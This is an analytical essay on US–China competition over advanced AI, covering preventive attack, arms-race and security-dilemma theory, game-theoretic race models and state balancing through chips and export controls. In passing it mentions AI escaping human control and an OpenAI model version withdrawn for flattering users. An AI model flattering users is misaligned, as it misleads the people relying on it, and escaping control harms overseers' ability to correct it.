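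Other writers are more worried. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by harming its rival, whatever the rival does, even though both would gain from cooperating. In this model, economic growth is highest when the United States and China cooperate, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable.

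Repeated play often helps people cooperate because each side can punish cheating in the next round. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why it may not help here. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. A gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other dies, so he can't retaliate. States would be in the same position only if a lead in AI were close to permanent. The RAND model works out what would follow if Washington and Beijing were in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't establish that they are.

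Simulated crises suggest what might push people towards an attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Its developers found that governments sometimes used military force when they thought they were falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The developers have become more concerned about this over time. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on RAND exercises in which participants advise a simulated US national security adviser during an AGI crisis. Participants who believed in a large first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

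Outside these games, at least one American analyst has argued that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China made a surprise breakthrough, even before it reached AGI.

### Beliefs matter more than the technology

Participants in those exercises did not know what AGI would be able to do, so they acted on what they expected. Mueller argues that real governments will be in the same position, so their beliefs about AI will affect the risk of war more than its actual power or rate of progress. A leader who believed even some of what enthusiasts claim for AGI, from unstoppable weapons to the power to manipulate a rival's politics, might see a rival's progress as a threat to national survival, whether or not such capabilities were possible.

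Fear alone would not be enough to cause a war. Mueller points out that deterrence would also have to fail, meaning leaders would have to decide that force was a good answer to their problem. He notes that states have often hated and feared each other, yet wars between them have been rare, especially in the past 80 years. He sees no clear reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

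Several features of AI make mistaken beliefs more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI capabilities like planes or missiles, and that existing measures of them are imprecise. Two governments could therefore both expect to win the same war. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

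A government can't always correct such beliefs by telling the truth. Before the war of 1904, Fearon writes, Russian leaders were sure Japan was too weak to attack them. Japan's leaders knew their army was better than Russia thought, but Russia would have had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they planned to win would have spoiled the plan. Conversely, a country with a modest AI programme might want to convince a frightened rival that it had no secret breakthrough, but it would say the same thing if it did have one.

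Mueller advises a country that leads in AI to avoid exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that the US government has little influence over such exaggeration, because companies have strong reasons to make large promises to investors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a harder dilemma in the later version of Burdette and Demelash's paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) writes in *Import AI 430* that experts can either tell policymakers how powerful AI may become and make an attack more likely, or keep quiet and hope that powerful AI brings stability when it arrives. He calls informing them the obvious answer, though not an ironclad one. Keeping quiet seems worse to me than he allows, because leaders who learned the truth suddenly would have less time to find a peaceful response.

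### Protect, threaten, reassure

Mueller groups the ways a state can avert a preventive attack into three approaches: protecting its AI programme, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring its rival. These mirror denial, punishment and assurance, respectively.

Protection includes hiding and hardening data centres, intercepting attacks, and spreading work across enough sites that no single loss is crippling. It does not depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise. But the state has to pay for it in advance, and an attacker can choose any remaining weak point. Some attacks are also so cheap that a rival might try them even with little chance of success. Mueller notes that a state can follow the same logic and destroy its rival's means of attack first, which could start the war it was trying to prevent.

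Threats may cost less, but the rival has to believe them. A state could make retaliation more believable by placing data centres near civilians, because a strike there would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues advise the opposite, building them far from cities. Threatening to retaliate only against the attacker's AI projects may not deter a country that is losing the race, since it might gladly give up its own programme to cripple the leader's. Threats also do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

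Reassurance could involve joint research, greater openness, or deliberately leaving some AI infrastructure exposed. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Reassurance comes closest to addressing the commitment problem itself, because it improves the peace that the weaker state expects. Fearon finds a precedent in the classical balance of power, in which states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains so that they would have less reason to attack. A leader in AI could similarly share chips or access to models, provided the other side could keep using them if relations worsened.

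The three approaches can work against each other. A state can't protect its data centres well and also leave them vulnerable enough to reassure rivals. The technology it shares may help a rival to attack, and the forces it needs for retaliation may frighten the rival they are meant to deter. Mueller sees fewer drawbacks in improving the tracing of covert attacks and making AI infrastructure more resilient, since neither gives a state much new power to attack others.

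### Two plans for the transition

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, combines protection with reassurance. He doesn't expect the United States and China to overcome their distrust by promising not to pre-empt each other, but he thinks such a promise could be a basis for further steps, such as cooperating against terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using its new capabilities, watch foreign AI programmes closely, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind.

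The most important part of the plan is resilience throughout society. Besides protecting data centres, Mazarr wants stronger cybersecurity, better disaster recovery and preparation to keep essential services running when systems fail. He thinks advanced AI is more likely to bring a series of separate dangers, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and models that escape control, than a single sudden bid for domination. Bombing a rival's data centres would do little about most of these dangers. He also wants the United States to be able to retaliate after any AI-enabled attack, as nuclear powers can after a nuclear attack.

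The *AGI Rideout* strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, also borrows from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and relies mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they evolved. The strategy's priority is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to leave later leaders as many options as possible. It does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

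The United States could begin AGI Rideout without China's agreement, so it would be easier to start than Mazarr's plan, which depends on mutual promises. It would also make the United States less tempted to attack, because a country that can withstand a rival's AI has less to fear from coming second. It would do less to reassure China, which would still face a growing American lead. Mazarr's promises address that fear more directly, but a promise not to attack a rival's AI programme does not solve the commitment problem, which is about whether a country can be trusted not to exploit its lead. His advice to keep investing could also add to China's fears if Beijing saw the investment as a bid for dominance.

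China would be safer if it built the same kind of resilience, because an American lead would then matter less. Both plans would take years, since they require strengthening power grids, hospitals and computer networks. A government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence within months might not think it could wait that long.

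## Is the competition over AI an arms race?

Governments would have less time to build that resilience if they were in an arms race. In an arms race, rivals build up their weapons faster than they otherwise would because each is responding to the other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before the First World War. Two countries that both spend heavily on AI are in an arms race only if AI is something like a weapon and each country is moving faster because of the other.

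In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by Paul Scharre, also quotes Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, who said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. Scharre thinks there is no such race, but he sees dangers in military competition over AI, including faster warfare and a loss of human control. Countries that believe they are in an arms race, even if they are wrong, may also cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems.

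Unlike battleships, AI is a general-purpose technology that companies develop mostly to make money. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that the leading firms are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. The first claim is weaker now that American forces have used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran, but the firms still face commercial pressure. If China abandoned AI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still compete with one another, perhaps at almost the same pace.

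A race also needs a finish line, which is why, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, there is no such thing as a GDP race. They define racing to AGI as developing AI mainly to reach it before others, which means avoiding rules that would slow one's own developers and trying to slow competitors. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to keep a general lead in technology, and they took the latter to be the dominant American aim. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, but it could be doing so for either reason.

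### What leaders say they want

American leaders talk as if they were in a race. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz has used the race with China as an argument against burdening AI developers with regulation. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to bring AI into a range of military systems, he said they had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth's statement fits the definition of an arms race best, because he was talking about military systems and treated a rival as the reason to hurry.

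Even some people who want to slow down accept much of this reasoning. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their companies were ahead of Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks a lead matters only if it gives one side a capability that changes what it can do to the other, such as a cyberweapon its rival cannot detect or recover from.

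The evidence about China is thinner. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which matches the reports that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who oppose a pause point to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But a company's ambitions don't establish what the Chinese government wants.

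Rendall and colleagues describe the "AI race" as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States, citing work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on technology companies' part in the race. If Chinese leaders hear this narrative and speed up in response, it will have helped to cause the race it describes.

### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

Countries can end up in an arms race even if they all only want to be safe. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that how likely this is depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence, and whether other states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

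Attack has the advantage if a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, or if a state does much better by striking first than by waiting. A peaceful state can arm without frightening other states if they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Otherwise, they have to guess what its weapons are for, and they may assume the worst.

| | Others cannot tell attack from defence | Others can tell them apart |
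|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | Most dangerous: even peaceful states threaten each other by arming | Peaceful states can signal their intentions, but aggression is tempting |
| Defence has the advantage | Arming causes some alarm, but states can become safe without endangering others much | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

Whether AI favours attack depends on how it is used. Rendall and colleagues cite the worry that AI could help states or terrorists invent new biological weapons. Attack probably has the advantage there, because a defender has to protect a whole population. In cybersecurity, AI helps both attackers and defenders. Jervis treated a secure second strike as a substitute for defence, so defence keeps the advantage among the great powers as long as nuclear deterrence survives. If superintelligence could overcome that deterrence, attacking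 and moving first would both bring enormous advantages.

Jervis's other question is whether outsiders can tell if a rival is preparing to attack or to defend itself. This is easier to answer for AI, because they usually can't. A model that finds flaws in software can help an engineer fix them or a spy exploit them. The political scientist Sarah Kreps writes in her volume with colleagues that progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Private companies also set their own timetables, so a new data centre might alarm Beijing even if Washington didn't intend it as a signal.

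AI therefore belongs in the left-hand column of the table, and its row depends on assumptions about the technology. The resilience plans in the last section would strengthen defence, and a rival could hardly mistake a hospital's backup systems for preparations to attack.

### How the risk of disaster changes the game

People often justify racing to build AI by saying that if they don't build it, a rival will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, explains that this argument treats the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on how dangerous racing is.

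Suppose winning a race to superintelligence is worth 10 to a state, losing it is worth −5, and mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side. If either state races, there is a probability *q* of a disaster worth −20 to both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

A state that races while its rival holds back can expect

10(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 10 − 30*q*.

This is more than 4, the value of restraint, only if *q* is below 0.2. If the rival is already racing, the state can expect −5(1 − *q*) − 20*q* if it holds back and 2.5(1 − *q*) − 20*q* if it joins in, so joining in is better for any *q* below 1. The table shows what a state can expect at two levels of risk.

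| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 7 | −6.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | −9.5 | −4.25 |

When the chance of disaster is 0.1, racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does. Both race and get a payoff of 0.25, when they could have had 4 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would not solve it, because each state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

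When the chance is 0.3, a state does best by doing whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but can each catch a hare alone. It is also called a trust dilemma, because each side would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would.

In this example, a state needs to be about 64 percent confident. If the chance of disaster were 0.5, about 29 percent would be enough. A greater fear of losing raises the confidence required. If losing were worth −15 instead of −5, the state would need to be 74 percent confident at *q* = 0.3. Warnings about enslavement to Chinese AI can therefore make restraint harder even between governments that take the dangers of AI seriously.

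A single government that underestimates the risk is enough to start a race, though. If one government thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1 and a second thinks it is 0.3, the first will race whatever the second does. The second will expect this and race too, even though it would have preferred to hold back. Hegseth's order suggests that he either considers the risk fairly low or thinks coming second would be very bad.

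### Why the formal models disagree

Several recent papers model the race in more detail and reach very different conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about what happens to a state that waits.

Katzke and Futerman consider the competition a trust dilemma. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, then argue that this makes racing to build it extremely dangerous. A rival would have reason to attack first. An AI able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if it escaped human control, and progress fast enough to produce such a lead would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. Even if the United States won the race and kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, so the country could lose its democracy.

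In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. A state that races alone gets only 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Their result follows from the low value of racing alone. They suggest that any non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval would make states prefer mutual restraint. If this means preferring it to racing alone, the claim is too strong, because a 10 percent chance of disaster was not enough in the game above. If the disaster were worth −200 instead of −20, a chance of about 3 percent would be enough, so the argument holds only if the disaster is fairly likely or extremely bad. Leaders who expect to control the AI themselves also may not see the concentration of power as a loss.

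Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result in a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries choose between a baseline approach and a faster one that neglects risks, and cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harm from acceleration exceeds the first-mover advantage. But the model assumes both countries have the same beliefs, so it can't show what happens when one takes the danger less seriously. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies*, which found mutual sabotage in a simpler game, also finds that adding the risks of misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

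Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much bleaker conclusion, that a worse disaster does not discourage racing at all. In Tan's model, a state decides whether to deploy AGI or let its rival deploy first. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the cost of disaster, and π the probability that the AI is safe. If the winner takes everything, a state that deploys can expect

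π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and a state that waits can expect

−(1 − π)*D*.

The disaster harms both equally, so it cancels out of the comparison. Deploying is better whenever *V* is larger than *I*/π, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AI is safe with probability 0.7, the prize is worth 5, deploying costs 1 and a disaster costs 20. A state can expect −3.5 if it deploys and −6 if it waits, so it deploys. If the disaster costs 200, the figures are −57.5 and −60, and the state still deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it the "suicide region". In this example, the region runs from about 1.4 to 10 when the disaster costs 20, and a worse disaster that costs 200 extends it to about 87.

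Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war does make a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, waiting gives no such protection. This argument depends on the assumption that if one state doesn't deploy, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system.

The same thing happens in the worked game once the rival is racing. The −20*q* for disaster is the same whether the state joins in or holds back, so it cannot affect the choice. But the worked game also lets both sides hold back, which Tan's comparison leaves out. Tan defends this omission by saying that the model describes a race already under way. The model may describe the last few weeks before two rivals deploy well, but it does little to show whether they have to get into that position. Even late in a race, a joint delay would be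 valuable, because in Tan's equations AI gets safer the longer developers work on it.

Tan suggests remedies, including liability for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. In the example with a disaster cost of 20, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 46 percent of the prize. But sharing the prize raises the commitment problem again, because the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it had won.

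A developer that trusts itself more than its rivals has a further reason to race. If it thinks its own AI would be safe with probability 0.7 and its rival's with probability 0.6, a disaster loss of 20 adds 2 to the value of going first, and a loss of 200 adds 20. The more such a developer fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to race. Tan sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have justified their companies' work. The effect reverses for a state that considers its rival more careful, but leaders rarely describe a rival that way.

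Roussel and colleagues find that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence, because pausing makes a state safer in their model. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, while a state that pauses to work on safety has no such risk if it wins. In their main case, with two equally capable states, a state that pauses while its rival races still wins about 18 percent of the time.

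For these two states, the result depends on the ratio of the harm from a disaster to the benefit of a safe win. If the ratio is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

Now suppose one state in the model is ahead and would win 90 percent of the time if both raced, and a disaster is twice as bad as a win is good. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it still has about a 67 percent chance of winning if the rival races. The follower races, because the leader's pause raises the follower's chance from 10 to 33 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Americans fear something close to this when anyone proposes a unilateral pause, though in this example pausing is still the leader's best choice.

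Their "pause", however, is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium, because even if both states pause, one of them eventually reaches superintelligence and, in the main case, takes the whole prize. If a state that paused had no chance of winning, its pause would not reduce the danger from a racing rival, and the harm from a disaster would cancel out as it does in Tan's model.

The 15 percent risk is also a judgement, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and the network of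 AI safety institutes agreed in 2024. American policy since then makes this trend look less steady.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In all of these models, haste is a source of danger. Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what rivals can do or where their limits lie. That period will be shorter if development is quick and also open enough for governments to follow. She also thinks AGI, once it arrives, could make crises less dangerous. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, and if rivals shared some of these forecasts, they would be less likely to misread each other.

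Her example is the early nuclear age. She writes that uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. But those crises came after the bomb arrived. If AGI followed the same pattern, reaching it sooner would start the dangerous period earlier but not necessarily shorten it.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same volume that speed causes accidents because developers under pressure cut corners. His best evidence is about companies. In 2025 they typically reported giving outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors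 did. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain some of the shorter timetables, but he thinks they can't explain why companies keep releasing models with known problems.

This is evidence of a commercial race, from which Brundage has to extrapolate to states. He expects armed forces to hand over more decisions to AI because delay will put them at a disadvantage. Automated systems on both sides could then react to each other so quickly that they start a "flash war" before anyone understands what is happening. He compares this to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. He also thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines and a shared understanding of deterrence.

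The disagreement is partly about timing. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, in which case faster development might shorten the ambiguous period by many years. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the ambiguous period is already short, and racing would save little time and leave less for testing.

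Kreps's argument also depends on openness at least as much as on speed. She assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and computing power, and admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A race makes that problem worse because it gives each side more reason to hide its best work. But openness is not always safer. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which developers who know too much about a rival's progress spend less on safety. Knowing exactly how close a rival is may reassure a government that had feared worse, but it may also lead a developer to skip final tests.

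## Do states balance against the leader in AI?

A government that falls behind in AI can develop its own (internal balancing) or ally with other weaker states against the leader (external balancing). It can also side with the leader and buy what it needs from it (bandwagoning), or stay on good terms with both sides and wait (hedging). A lead in AI is worth much less if it drives other states to combine against the leader than if they accept it.

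### Four predictions

Kenneth Waltz argued in his 1979 book *Theory of International Politics* that states tend to balance against power. Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, considers this one of the book's few clear predictions. Waltz thought it would hold wherever states want to survive and have no authority above them. States don't have to aim for a balance, and balancing may not prevent war. On this view, a single dominant state can't last. Lynch and Hoffman (2020), in *Past Eras of Great Power Competition*, describe how smaller states are supposed to combine against it and wear it down until others overtake it.

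Stephen Walt also expects states to balance, but against threats rather than power alone. How threatening a country is depends on its power, how close it is, how well equipped it is to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Walt's evidence came mainly from alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979. His theory also explains why so many countries sided with the United States in the Cold War. Although the American coalition was much stronger, they found the Soviet Union more threatening.

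According to Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, states stop balancing once one of them is far enough ahead. If no realistic coalition could match the leader, opposing it requires large sacrifices and achieves little. Robert Gilpin had similarly argued that weaker states seldom challenge a dominant one because they expect to fail.

States that can't match the leader's military power, or don't want to, may try to restrain the leader through international institutions, diplomacy and economic policy. T. V. Paul calls this soft balancing. The usual example is from 2003, when France, Germany and Russia opposed the American invasion of Iraq at the United Nations rather than by arming themselves. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026), which Paul co-wrote, lists soft balancing and economic statecraft among the non-military strategies that states increasingly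 use.

| Theorist | What states respond to | What a growing American lead in AI should lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz | Power | China builds up its own AI, and other states lean towards China |
| Walt | Threat | States oppose whichever country they fear more, even if it is behind |
| Brooks and Wohlforth | Power, up to a point | Balancing fades once the lead looks unbeatable |
| Paul | Power they can't or won't match | States use rules, standards and trade to restrain the United States |

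Between them, these theories can explain almost anything after the fact. Vasquez complains that scholars have treated balancing against power, balancing against threats and even bandwagoning as support for the same school of thought, which amounts to "Heads, I win; tails, you lose." To avoid this, we can state in advance what would count against each theory. Waltz's would be weakened if Europe, Japan and South Korea moved closer to the United States as its lead grew, and Brooks and Wohlforth's if China tried harder to catch up even after it had no chance of succeeding.

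### How often states have balanced in the past

The standard examples of balancing are the European coalitions that defeated one would-be hegemon after another. In 1994 the historian Paul Schroeder examined 300 years of European politics and found that states did not usually balance. Many hid from the threat, for instance by staying neutral. Some tried what he called transcending, or settling a conflict through law or a general agreement. In 1785, small German states that couldn't stop Austria or Prussia by force appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own. Others joined the stronger side, often for profit. After Peter the Great defeated the Swedish army, smaller powers sided with Russia to get a share of Sweden's empire.

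Even Europe's response to Napoleon may be a poor example of balancing. *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001) examines the claim that European states failed for years to balance against France, although it plainly threatened them. Much of Europe accommodated Napoleon for a long period, and the coalition that finally beat him formed only after he had lost most of an army in Russia.

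In Elman, Elman and Schroeder's *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), the political scientists Colin and Miriam Elman argue that Schroeder misreads Waltz, who allowed that states sometimes fail to balance. When there are several great powers, for example, each may leave resisting to another. But the Elmans concede that Schroeder's evidence that states rarely balance is a real problem for Waltz's theory.

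The broadest test, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), looks beyond modern Europe to eight cases covering more than two thousand years. It found no general tendency towards balance. Assyria and Rome came to dominate the states around them, and Qin conquered its Chinese rivals one after another. The victims often failed to combine because each hoped that others would bear the burden, or because they recognised the danger too late. The difficulty of governing conquered land often limited conquerors more than balancing did. A review of four books on the subject, summarised by its author in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), concludes that the stronger versions of the theory can't survive the evidence, though a weaker one might.

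States can also choose to accommodate a rising power. Lynch and Hoffman compare four great-power rivalries since the late eighteenth century, three of which led to war. In the fourth, the United States overtook Britain and became its ally. Walt's theory that states balance against threats explains this case better than Waltz's theory that they balance against power, since Germany was closer to Britain than the United States was and seemed more dangerous.

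All this makes it risky to assume that a coalition would form against a country that dominated AI. The obstacles might be greater than they were for Rome's neighbours. A country that joined such a coalition could lose access to the leader's chips and models, while one that stayed out would keep its access and still benefit if the coalition succeeded. Coalitions also take time to form, and if automated research made a lead decisive within months, other governments might still be debating whether the lead was real.

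### What nuclear weapons leave for relative power to decide

States might also balance less against a leader in AI because some can already protect themselves with nuclear weapons. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea to show why the balance of power matters less than it did before nuclear weapons. The country has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's and 2 percent of China's. In the past it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now, Fearon argues, it can deter an invasion without an ally, and neither America's thousands of extra warheads nor the other three countries' vastly larger economies change that. Fearon compares the contest to an auction rather than a wrestling match, with North Korea able to bid by raising the risk of nuclear war.

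North Korea is an imperfect example because nobody had invaded it in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had a defence treaty with China, and Fearon notes that Seoul is dangerously exposed to ordinary missiles. But his general point doesn't depend on North Korea, since an invader has good reason to fear any country that could destroy its cities.

If he is right, nuclear weapons weaken Waltz's prediction for China, the country with the best chance of matching American AI. In Waltz's theory, states balance in order to survive, but China's nuclear forces already make an invasion very unlikely, so it could come second and survive. Countries without nuclear weapons have more to fear from a dominant AI power, but few of them could build frontier AI themselves. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that their nuclear forces would survive an American attack, however, they would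 have a powerful reason to catch up in AI.

Relative power still matters in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Taiwan is the most important case. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on the island. But once several states have AGI, he expects defenders to gain more from it than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing ground. Each side might also hesitate if it suspected the other had hacked its military networks, because it couldn't be confident that a complicated operation would work.

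A lead in AI would probably matter most in economic coercion. Nuclear weapons do little to deter such coercion, because hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a shipment of chips. China's nuclear arsenal did not stop the United States from restricting China's chip supply. Segal adds that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation.

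Fearon is right that superior American strength has not made North Korea give up its weapons programme or change its other policies. But North Korea trades little with the rest of the world, and its leaders think their survival depends on those weapons. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on foreign AI would have much more to lose, and its supplier would probably ask for something less important.

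### China's chips and open models

China's effort to make its own chips is the most obvious candidate for internal balancing. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014. The fund's third round, established in May 2024, had about $47 billion (344 billion yuan) in capital. Over the past decade China has also developed a plan for "military-civil fusion", which Segal says speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to its armed forces. The plan is better evidence of balancing than the chip fund because its purpose is partly military.

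China's chip programme also has a commercial explanation. China imports hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips a year, and any government would like its own companies to have some of that business. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all supported their chip industries long before governments worried about AGI.

One way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at what the government does when they predict different actions. A company that cared only about profit would buy the best chips it could get. In September 2025 Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. This hurt the companies' business but made the country less dependent on an American supplier, as one would expect if China were balancing. But governments have often protected young industries for purely economic reasons, and Beijing may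 also have wanted leverage in trade talks.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are weaker evidence of balancing. Balancing is supposed to increase a state's own power, but a Chinese company that publishes a model makes it available to Americans too. A company that trails the leaders also has a commercial reason to give its models away, since it can win users and developers and then earn money from cloud services. Meta, an American company, did much the same with its Llama models, which suggests that a company can publish models without trying to balance against another state.

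Chinese models could still have the effect of soft balancing. If a government can run one on its own computers, an American threat to cut off access to Claude or ChatGPT matters less. DeepSeek and Alibaba might never have intended this, but Waltz thought balances form whether or not states aim for them. However, his theory is about states that want to survive, so it does little to explain the behaviour of companies seeking customers.

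### American export controls

The United States was already ahead in AI when it began to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so it was trying to keep its primacy rather than balance against a leader. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that, in technologies such as advanced chips, the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The next month, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023, after Nvidia designed new chips that stayed just within the limits.

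This policy cost American chip companies a lot of business, so commercial interest doesn't explain it well. But commercial interest may explain some of the support for it, since American AI developers benefit when their Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

Later decisions are harder to interpret. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. A government that wanted the largest possible lead would not do this. Supporters of such sales argue that they preserve American influence by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology and taking business from Chinese chipmakers like Huawei. If they are right, either selling chips or withholding them could be a way to keep primacy, so observers could not infer Washington's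 goal from either policy alone.

The controls also help to test Waltz against Walt. The American lead in chips was large well before 2022, but Chinese companies were content to buy from Nvidia. The state's investment fund already existed, so the controls can't be why China wanted its own chips. But they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products, and they showed Beijing that Washington would use its advantage. If the controls made China's efforts more urgent, China was responding to a change in American intentions more than to a change in American power, which fits Walt's theory better. The comparison is only suggestive, because AI also became much more valuable after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that would have increased China's demand for chips under any American policy.

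China also used its economic leverage in October 2025, when it announced broad licensing rules for exports of rare earths, metals needed for many high-technology products. Exports for making the most advanced chips would need case-by-case approval. China suspended the rules the next month as part of a trade truce with the United States. The rules are a clearer case of economic statecraft than the open models, because the state itself acted and there was little commercial reason to turn customers away.

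### What other states are doing

Most countries can't match either leader, so they have to decide how much to depend on them. Many talk about AI sovereignty, meaning control over their own chips, data centres and models. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion in AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. A European data centre full of Nvidia chips would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but not on American hardware. The plan looks more like hedging than balancing, and it may simply be an attempt to create European jobs and companies.

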